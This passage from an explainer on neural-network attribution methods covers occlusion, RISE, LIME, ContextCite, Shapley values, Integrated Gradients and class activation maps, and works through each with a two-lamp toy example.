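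In the two-lamp network, removing an input means switching a lamp off. Without the first lamp the output falls from 1 to 0.5, and without the second it stays at 1, so occlusion gives (0.5, 0). The second lamp gets an attribution of 0 because the first alone pushes the dial to its maximum. The attributions add up to 0.5 even though the lamps together raised the dial by 1, so occlusion does not satisfy completeness. If both lamps were at full brightness, occlusion would give (0, 0). Similarly, covering either dog in a photograph of two dogs can leave the score almost unchanged because the other dog is still visible.

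### Prediction difference analysis

A grey square is a poor substitute for "unknown". The method that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008 instead averages the prediction over the values that a missing feature could have had. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted this to images as prediction difference analysis. For each patch w of 10 by 10 pixels, the algorithm does the following:

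1. It draws ten possible contents for the patch, given the pixels in a slightly larger patch around it.
2. It runs the network on each version and averages the probability of class c.
3. It scores the patch by the change in the logarithm of the odds, where odds = p/(1 − p):

WE(w) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without w).

Each pixel then gets the average score of all the patches that contain it. If removing a patch lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1 and the score is 3.2. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 scores 3.5, even though the probability changes much less. A negative score means the patch was evidence against the class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the prediction while parts of the body counted against it, probably because those parts looked like the network's second choice, a white wolf.

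The replacements come from a multivariate normal distribution, which Zintgraf and colleagues fitted to about 25,000 patches in the 2016 version of the method. Because the draws depend on the surrounding pixels, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the network and is hard to predict from its neighbours. This concentrates the heatmap on the object, but it can hide a patch that the network uses if the surrounding pixels predict it well.

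Sliding the patch one pixel at a time over a 224-by-224 image gives 46,225 positions and, with ten draws each, more than 460,000 runs. The 2017 version took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

Zintgraf and colleagues also applied the method to brain MRI scans of 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The scans measured fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to microscopic tissue damage. The classifier was a logistic regression, not a deep network, and its accuracy was 69.3% on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. Neuroscientists often explain such a classifier by plotting its weights, which are the same for every patient. The prediction difference maps were specific to each patient and less scattered than the weights, although averaging over overlapping patches would smooth any map. The study shows how a physician could view such a map, but no expert checked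 the highlighted regions against known effects of HIV, and Zintgraf and colleagues claim "no medical validity".

### Random masks

Prediction difference analysis still removes one patch at a time, so it has the same trouble with redundant evidence as occlusion. RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image I by a random mask M with values between 0 (black) and 1 (unchanged), and repeats this with thousands of masks. The attribution of pixel λ is

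S(λ) ≈ (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where N is the number of masks, E[M] is the average mask value and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the masks contain only zeros and ones, this is the average prediction over the masks that keep the pixel, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

RISE makes each mask from a 7-by-7 grid. It switches each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crops it at a random offset. Switching pixels independently would create far too many possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that isolated pixel changes can make a network's score jump. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

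If the masks switch each lamp on or off equally often, RISE gives the first lamp a score of 1 and the second a score of 0.75. Both scores look large because an input that the network ignores would get 0.625, the average output over all masks, rather than 0. So only the differences between pixels in a RISE heatmap are informative.

In a photograph of sheep, a network also detected a cow. The RISE heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which the network may have mistaken for a cow because its training data contained few black sheep. The RISE paper also compared methods by deletion curves, which later sections discuss. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.142 for occlusion, 0.122 for LIME with 1,000 samples and 0.108 for RISE with 8,000 masks. But RISE used far more queries, and the test blacked out pixels just as RISE does.

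### Searching for the best mask

Random masks waste many queries on regions that don't matter. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi proposed searching for a small region whose removal lowers the score as much as possible. The search adjusts the mask m to minimise

f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ x′) + λ · Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ),

where x′ is the replacement image and λ sets the price of removing a pixel. They also penalised jagged masks, because the search can otherwise find scattered pixels that fool the network without showing what it normally uses.

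The search follows the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, so it needs more than query access to the model. Saturation can also stop the search. In the two-lamp network, both gradients are zero at (1, 0.5), so a search that starts with nothing removed stops immediately.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier and any input that one can divide into meaningful parts. For an image, the steps are:

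1. Divide the image into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies with random segments greyed out. Describe each copy by a list z with a 1 for each segment kept and a 0 for each one removed.
3. Run the network on each copy.
4. Fit a weighted sum g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d to the outputs by minimising Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))².

Copies closer to the original get a larger weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The coefficients w₁, …, w_d are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues kept only a few segments, ten in their image examples, so that a person could understand the result.

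For text, the parts removed are words. One classifier, a support vector machine rather than a deep network, separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", a shortcut that was not apparent from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

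Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two kinds of network behavior that LIME can't express. If a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single segment is responsible. If the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum describes it well.

In the lamp example, the fitted coefficients depend on how the copies are weighted. Suppose the four on-off combinations appear equally often. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. With LIME's weights and σ = 1, a copy has weight 1 if both lamps are on, 0.37 if one is off and 0.14 if both are off, and the coefficients become 0.63 and 0.13. As we favour copies close to the original more strongly, the coefficients approach occlusion's (0.5, 0).

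### How segments and sampling change a LIME result

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. With only a few copies of the two-lamp input, the combination with both lamps off might not come up, and the fit would then give (0.5, 0). If instead the combination with only the second lamp on were missing, the fit would give (1, 0).

An image has many more segments, and the number of combinations doubles with each added segment. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) reports that hiding about half of the segments at random can damage an image so much that the network gives nearly the same low output for every copy. The fit then has almost no variation to explain.

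In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the segments matter. They trained a network to sort scanned documents into 16 types and ran LIME repeatedly on invoices, budgets and forms. Consistency is the average rank correlation between runs, and R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the weighted sum explains.

| Segments | Consistency | R² |
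|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Plain 4-by-4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes plus 30-by-10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

In the study by Telnoff and colleagues, the number of segments seems to matter more for consistency than their meaning does. The most consistent segments were 16 plain rectangles placed without regard to the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the results much less consistent. Telnoff and colleagues instead attribute the better results to segments that match the document's structure. The best fit in the study left over 40% of the variation unexplained.

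Meaningful segments also helped expose a known shortcut: many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal their type. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five segments in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. A superpixel often merged the small code with the background around it. The comparison favours text boxes because the researchers chose the 15 documents by the text-box result, but it shows that a user of the SLIC version could easily have missed the shortcut.

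Small changes to the image can also move the segments. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that LIME is sensitive to added noise for this reason, and recommends letting a domain expert adjust the segments. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that the choice of segmentation algorithm changed the results on biological images too.

### What to put in the gap

A more basic problem with all these methods is that they give the network inputs unlike its training data, and it wasn't trained to respond to them sensibly. If the score for "dog" falls when a grey square covers a dog's ear in a photograph, the fall alone doesn't show whether the ear was evidence for "dog" or the square was evidence for something else.

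Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region shown on a plain background, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon" whatever the region contains. Each common replacement has its own weakness:

| Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Black or grey | Adds sharp edges, and barely changes a region that already has that colour |
| Mean colour of the segment | The outline and the colour can still reveal the object |
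| Blur | The network can often recognise a small region from what remains |
| Random pixel values | Avoids a plain coloured shape, but adds a texture not found in photographs |
| Generated content | The generator may redraw the object, and each copy takes longer to make |

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes random pixels as a way to avoid accidentally adding new features.

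The choice of replacement affects the result. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) used the same heatmaps to order the removal of pixels from ImageNet photographs, but tried three different replacements. For heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, the average class probability during removal was 0.25 with black, 0.28 with the mean colour of the collection and 0.32 with blur. The probability may have been lowest with black because black removed more of the evidence or because it disturbed the network more.

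Generated replacements should reduce this ambiguity. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, first tried eight fixed colours in LIME on a photograph that the network labelled "band-aid". None of them made the band-aid the most important segment. The authors then filled the gaps with LaMa, a network trained to complete images, and the band-aid came first. They also compared LaMa with an older generator, DeepFill:

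| | Mean colour | DeepFill | LaMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Agreement between runs (1 is perfect) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | about 9 | about 12 |

Images filled in by DeepFill were less realistic than images with plain patches of colour, so generated replacements aren't always closer to real photographs. On a test that crops the image to the highlighted region and classifies the crop, the best LaMa version averaged −1.82 and ordinary LIME −1.63, where lower is better. The gain is modest, and scores varied widely across the 100 images tested.

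LaMa can also restore the object that was meant to be removed. When a removed segment didn't quite cover three rose hips, the generator used the visible edges to paint them back in, and the network's confidence stayed high. Lindl and colleagues solved this by extending each gap by a few pixels.

Realistic replacements keep the network on familiar inputs, but they make the attribution depend on correlations in the data as well as on the network. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing a feature with a fixed value, with values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, and with values that fit the features still present. The last two agree only if the features are independent. Suppose the first lamp is always twice as bright as the second. If we remove either lamp and fill in a value that fits the other, we restore its original brightness, so the output doesn't change and occlusion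 gives (0, 0). Switching the lamps off instead gives (0.5, 0).

Unrealistic replacements also create a security problem. *LIMEcraft* cites experiments by Slack and colleagues in which LIME's altered inputs were clearly distinguishable from the training data. A dishonest developer can exploit this by building a classifier that recognises such inputs and makes fair predictions only on them.

### Training a model to predict the ranking

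Because these methods require so many queries, researchers have trained a second network to predict a heatmap in one step. Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA), by Schinagl and colleagues, learns to rank the regions of an image by importance. During training, it removes regions from the image in the predicted order and also adds them to a blank image in that order. Training favors rankings that make the class probability fall quickly as regions are removed and rise quickly as they are added.

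Sorting the regions makes training difficult because a small change in a region's value usually leaves the order unchanged, which gives no gradient to learn from. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training, in which a region can be partly in first place and partly in second. The classifier stays fixed.

On a vision transformer, AHA took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 13.6 seconds for a method that optimises the order for each image separately. Each new classifier needs its own explainer, and training one took about 4.5 hours on four graphics processors. Training also requires suitable images and gradients from the classifier, so query access alone is no longer enough.

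A learned explainer can keep producing plausible heatmaps after the network it explains has changed. In a further experiment, the researchers retrained a classifier on data where every picture of sunglasses contained a small white circle, and the classifier learned to rely on the circle. An explainer trained on the original classifier still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. It highlighted the circle only after the researchers adjusted it for a few steps using gradients from the retrained classifier.

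### Removing passages from a language model's context

Language models often answer questions from documents supplied with the question, and a user may want to know which passages led to an answer. ContextCite, introduced by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues in 2024, adapts the idea behind LIME to find them. It splits the documents into sentences, deletes random subsets and computes the probability of the model's original answer after each deletion. It then fits a weighted sum to the log-odds of that probability, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, a few dozen deletions can be enough to fit the sum, even for a long context.

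Deleting text avoids part of the replacement problem, since a document with a sentence missing is still a document, but deletion can leave a pronoun without the name it refers to. If two passages state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, simpler methods that delete one passage at a time give both a score of zero. Random deletion also produces contexts in which both are missing, so a weighted sum can divide the credit between them.

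Unlike an ordinary citation, a high score means that the answer depended on the passage, not just that the passage supports it. Deleting a supporting passage changes little if the model would have given the same answer from its training. A false passage can also score high, which makes the method useful for finding planted passages that have misled the model.

Later work has mainly reduced the computation required. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the effect of deleting each passage by reusing earlier computations, testing groups of passages before single ones and using a smaller model in place of the large one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses deletions only in training, to learn how much each part of the model's attention mechanism predicts the effect of a deletion. The method can then estimate that effect for a new answer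 from the model's attention weights. It needs access to the model's internals, whereas ContextCite works without it if the system reports the probability of a given answer.

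## Dividing the prediction among the inputs: Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Removing one lamp at a time gave attributions of 0.5 and 0, which account for only half of the output. Each lamp's effect depends on whether the other is already on, so a single comparison can't capture it. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect over many small steps. Both methods satisfy completeness, but they divide the output differently.

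### The average over all orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value that bears his name in 1953, as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are features and the earnings are the change in the network's output. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it joins. Then average the credits over every possible order. Two lamps have only two orders:

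| Order | Credit to the first lamp | Credit to the second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| First lamp, then second | 1 | 0 |
| Second lamp, then first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In general, let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

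The last bracket is the effect of adding feature i to the set S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that occlusion fits the same formula with different weights. Occlusion puts all the weight on the case where every other feature is present.

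Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Completeness** (called efficiency in game theory): the attributions add up to the whole change in output.
- **Symmetry**: two features that have the same effect on every set get the same attribution.
- **Dummy**: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity**: if v is a weighted sum of two other functions, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

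Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also works as a shortcut for the lamps. One can write any v as a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which equals 1 if all the members of some set are present and 0 otherwise. For such a function the axioms leave no choice. Features outside the set get nothing, and the members share the 1 equally. Linearity then settles every other case. For the lamps,

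v = 1·[first lamp on] + 0.5·[second lamp on] − 0.5·[both on].

The −0.5 is the light that the dial can't show. We assign half of it to each lamp, so the first gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

### Sampling and KernelSHAP

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, or more than a million for 20 features. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. A photograph has far more pixels than that, so users usually group them into segments and still have to approximate.

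The simplest approximation averages over a random sample of orders. For the first lamp, each order gives a credit of either 1 or 0.5, so the average of 100 random orders is typically within about 0.025 of the true 0.75. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Each order takes one run per feature, so Sundararajan and colleagues count 10,000 runs for a single order on an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

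*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), found a way to use each run for all the features at once. Its method, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum to the outputs for many partly masked copies, as LIME does, but weights a copy that keeps k of the n features by

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives nearly empty copies just as much weight as nearly complete ones. For the empty and the complete copy the formula gives infinite weight, which means that the fit must match the output exactly in both cases.

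For the lamps, these two conditions require a constant of 0 and coefficients that add up to 1. The best fit that meets them minimises (1 − w₁)² + (0.5 − w₂)², which gives w₁ = 0.75 and w₂ = 0.25. KernelSHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly if it uses every copy. In practice it uses a sample of them, so its results vary from run to run.

Knowing the model's structure can speed up the computation. TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for models built from decision trees. DeepSHAP, for neural networks, combines the Shapley values of small components using DeepLIFT's multipliers, but this loses the guarantee that the axioms provide. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show this with a network that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, against a baseline of zeros. DeepSHAP gives the inputs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃,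 but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃). For the whole function, each input's Shapley value is 1/3. You et al. found that AttnLRP's results also depend on the order of multiplication.

Sundararajan and Najmi also correct the SHAP paper's claim that three properties are enough to single out the Shapley value. These properties are that the attributions add up correctly, missing features get zero, and a feature's attribution does not fall when its effect on every set stays the same or grows. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order also has all three. For the lamps, such a rule could give (1, 0). Excluding it requires symmetry as well.

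### Two meanings of "absent"

The axioms apply to v but don't determine what v(S) should be for a network that needs a value for every input. In the lamp example, an absent lamp was switched off. SHAP instead averages the output over values that the missing features take in the data. As with occlusion, one can draw these values independently of the features present, which is called the marginal (or interventional) version, or condition on those features so that the new values fit them, which is called the conditional (or observational) version.

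Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example where the versions differ. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data the two features are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 equally often. For the input (1, 1), v(S) is:

| Features present | Replace independently | Condition on those present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
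| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **(0.5, 0)** | **(0.25, 0.25)** |

If we know that x₂ is 1, we also know that x₁ is 1. The conditional version therefore gives x₂ half the credit, even though the model never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent replacement on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, and we can set one input without changing another, however closely the two are linked in the world. The SHAP paper defined its values by conditioning and treated independent replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the correct definition and argue that attempts to improve on it make SHAP worse.

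Sundararajan and Najmi found further problems with conditioning. If every value in an input is unique in the training data, any single feature identifies the whole case, so all the features get equal attributions whatever the model does. They also trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could easily conclude from such values that it does when it doesn't.

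The main argument for conditioning is that independent replacement runs the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, 0) in the example above. Credit for unused features can also be informative. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which a lender's model might use a neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. A conditional attribution can reveal this indirect influence by giving credit to race. However, the paper concludes that both versions have serious problems.

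Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice should depend on the purpose. They tested each version where they expected it to do better:

- For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features, set up to ten of them to their average values in turn, and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The odds fell much faster with the ranking from independent replacement. That result was close to inevitable, since in a linear model this version of the Shapley value equals the change from setting a feature to its average.
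- For gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking spread credit over the group and found more of the 40 genes. However, they could get a similar spread by training a different linear model, one that shares weight among correlated genes.

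Independent replacement therefore seems the better choice for someone who wants to know what a network used, as long as they remember that it produces impossible inputs. It is also the version most people get. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default, while the conditional version requires estimating a distribution for every possible set of features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a third version, in which each absent feature varies independently of all the others, to be the clearest. But this version produces even more impossible inputs, so being clear to analysts doesn't mean it describes the network faithfully.

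### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients around two axioms. One of them, sensitivity, requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this axiom when the output saturates.

The second, implementation invariance, requires equal attributions for two networks that give the same output for every input. DeepLIFT and LRP violate it. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1 − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂) are the same function as long as the inputs aren't negative. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

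The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The network receives the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. With a black baseline, the images in between are darker copies of the photograph. Completeness follows from the chain rule. In each small step, multiplying each feature's gradient by that feature's change and summing over the features gives the change in the output, so the features' totals over all steps add up to f(x) − f(x′).

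For the lamps, the path runs through the points (α, 0.5α), as if one turned up both dimmers together. The total light is 1.5α. The gradient for each lamp is 1 until the total reaches 1, at α = 2/3, and 0 afterwards, so its average along the path is 2/3. Multiplying this average by the changes in brightness, 1 and 0.5, gives (0.667, 0.333). DeepLIFT gave the same numbers here, but the two methods can differ, as in the example with the two ReLU networks.

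In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over m points. Each point takes one gradient computation, and completeness provides a check on whether m is large enough. If we use the midpoint of each step for the lamps, four steps put the points at α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradient is 1 at three of them, so the average is 0.75 instead of 0.667:

| Steps | First lamp | Second lamp | Sum (should be 1) |
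|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.975 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.335 | 1.005 |
| Exact | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the correct sum, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the sum is wrong, more steps are needed. A correct sum shows only that the arithmetic is accurate enough, because different ways of dividing the prediction can have the same sum. The Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.25 also add up to 1, as would values of 1 and 0.

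They also applied the method to a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. Most of the highlighted words made sense, such as "how many" for questions with a numeric answer. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The method let them find this shortcut without knowing what to look for.

### The baseline problem

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients, like gradient times input, gives black pixels no credit however much the network relies on them, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for those pixels. With a white baseline, white pixels get no credit instead.

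Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. A low score isn't enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed alteration can score zero for "elephant", and a heatmap that used it as the baseline would show traces of the microscope photograph. An all-black image and random noise both meet the two conditions. They prefer black because it may give cleaner edges, a reason that concerns the heatmap's plausibility. For text, they set every word's vector to zero. This doesn't correspond to a valid text, but unimportant words tend to get small vectors in training.

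The choice of baseline can make an explanation more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that has the applicant's own age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

If no single baseline is the obvious choice, one can average over many. Expected Gradients draws baselines at random from the data and averages the resulting attributions. A dark pixel then gets credit from every baseline in which it is brighter. The attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. For the lamps, suppose we average over two baselines, one with both lamps off and one with both at full brightness. With the bright baseline, the dial stays at 1 along the whole path, so both lamps get 0. The average is (0.333, 0.167), which sums to 0.5. Averaging avoids an arbitrary choice of one image,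 but the result depends on the collection of baselines and is harder to describe than a comparison with black.

### Other paths

The straight line is also a choice. If we switch the first lamp fully on before the second, the first gets all the credit. In the opposite order, each gets 0.5. Any path that never dims either lamp gives the first lamp between 0.5 and 1. The Shapley value averages a lamp's credit over the two orders. For n features, it averages over all n! orders of switching them on one at a time.

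Sundararajan and Najmi describe a closer link between the two methods. If we divide each lamp's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values with every step as a separate feature, the result approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink. With just two steps per lamp, the six possible orders happen to average exactly (0.667, 0.333).

Darkened photographs are unlike the training data and can add noise to the heatmap, so researchers have proposed other paths. Some adapt to the network's gradients to avoid noisy regions, and others begin with a blurred image and gradually sharpen it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows a supplied causal graph, so that a feature can get credit for its effect on other features. This method gives up one of the standard axioms, and others hold only if the graph meets certain conditions.

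Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the division of credit along it. They prove that, for a fixed path, a few axioms allow only the rule used by Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its change and adds up these products along the path. The axioms include linearity and the requirement that a feature's attribution depend only on its own products. The theorem doesn't exclude rules that give up these axioms, such as IDGI, which *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as dividing each small change in the score roughly in proportion to the squared gradients.

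To construct the path, Zhang and colleagues train a generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images. They run it backwards from the photograph to find a starting point, and integrate the classifier's gradients along the trajectory. This keeps the classifier being explained from influencing the path. The attributions varied less when they retrained the generative model with different random seeds, and did about as well as other path methods on a deletion test. In the ideal case, each trajectory is a straight line and the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a separate baseline for every image, so it is in effect a new way to choose the baseline.

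### Which axioms single out which method

Sundararajan and colleagues originally justified the straight-line path by arguing first that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and second that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to both steps.

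They repair the first step by adding the axiom that no feature may get a negative attribution if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this axiom leaves only methods that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are such methods, so choosing between them requires more axioms.

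Proportionality is an argument for Integrated Gradients. It requires credit to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. The dial responds only to the total light, and the first lamp is twice as bright as the second, so the attributions must be (0.667, 0.333). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, completeness, linearity, the axiom on negative attributions and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its attribution.

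Demand monotonicity favours the Shapley value. This axiom requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must not lower the feature's attribution either. Suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is all zeros and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, so when x₁ rises from 2 to 4, its attribution falls from 2 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi show that, for a fixed baseline, the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity together with symmetry, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. Both axioms sound reasonable, so the mathematics can show what one gives up with each method but not which method is right.

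Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, question whether such lists of axioms are a good foundation. They show that for a smooth network, completeness, dummy and linearity force every attribution to equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. With a further continuity condition, the remainder is small if the network is nearly linear. This may explain why different methods often produce similar heatmaps, and suggests they could share the weaknesses of gradient times input. But the bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so the methods may still differ considerably on images.

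They keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. With one natural choice for these boxes, and two features between 0 and 1, a feature's attribution is the average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. For the lamps this gives 1 and 0.875. These attributions no longer add up to the output, and a feature that the network ignored would get the average output instead of zero, as it would in RISE.

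## Heatmaps from convolutional layers and from attention

Several popular methods read heatmaps from values the network already computes, instead of calculating an attribution for every pixel or word. The later layers of an image network retain the rough location of each pattern, and transformers compute attention weights that link one token to another. Reading a heatmap from these values takes at most one backward pass, but the heatmap's meaning depends on what the network does with those values afterwards.

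### Why late layers keep a coarse map

A convolutional layer applies the same small sets of weights at every position of its input. Each set produces one channel, a grid of activations that shows how strongly a pattern appears at each position. Each cell in the grid depends on the area around the corresponding position in the photograph. The network shrinks the grid several times, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels typically ends up as a grid of 14 by 14 or 7 by 7 cells, with hundreds of channels.

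A fully connected layer combines all the cells, so its units no longer correspond to any place in the photograph. The *Grad-CAM* paper therefore treats the last convolutional layer as the best compromise, because its units respond to meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, and still have known positions.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each channel over the grid and pass the averages to a linear output layer. Let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), Z the number of cells, w_k the weight from channel k to class c, and b_c the bias. The class score is

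S_c = b_c + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_{i,j} A_k(i, j).

Swapping the two sums gives

S_c − b_c = (1/Z) · Σ_{i,j} M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j).

The grid M_c is the class activation map, or CAM. Its mean equals the class score minus the bias. (Zhou and colleagues add up the cells instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.)

A grid of 2 by 2 cells with two channels and no bias is enough to check this:

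| Cell | Channel one (weight 1) | Channel two (weight −1) | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| **Mean** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The score is 1·1 − 1·0.5 = 0.5, which equals the mean of the map. This equality is completeness at the last convolutional layer, with a baseline of all-zero activations.

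The map therefore can't serve as a second opinion on the prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, call it a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence that the score already summarises. If the network confidently reports a disease that isn't there, the map will show strong evidence for it somewhere. The map does add the location of the evidence. Moving the 4 from the top left to the bottom left would leave the score at 0.5, but a physician might care a lot whether the evidence lies in the lung or in a corner of the X-ray.

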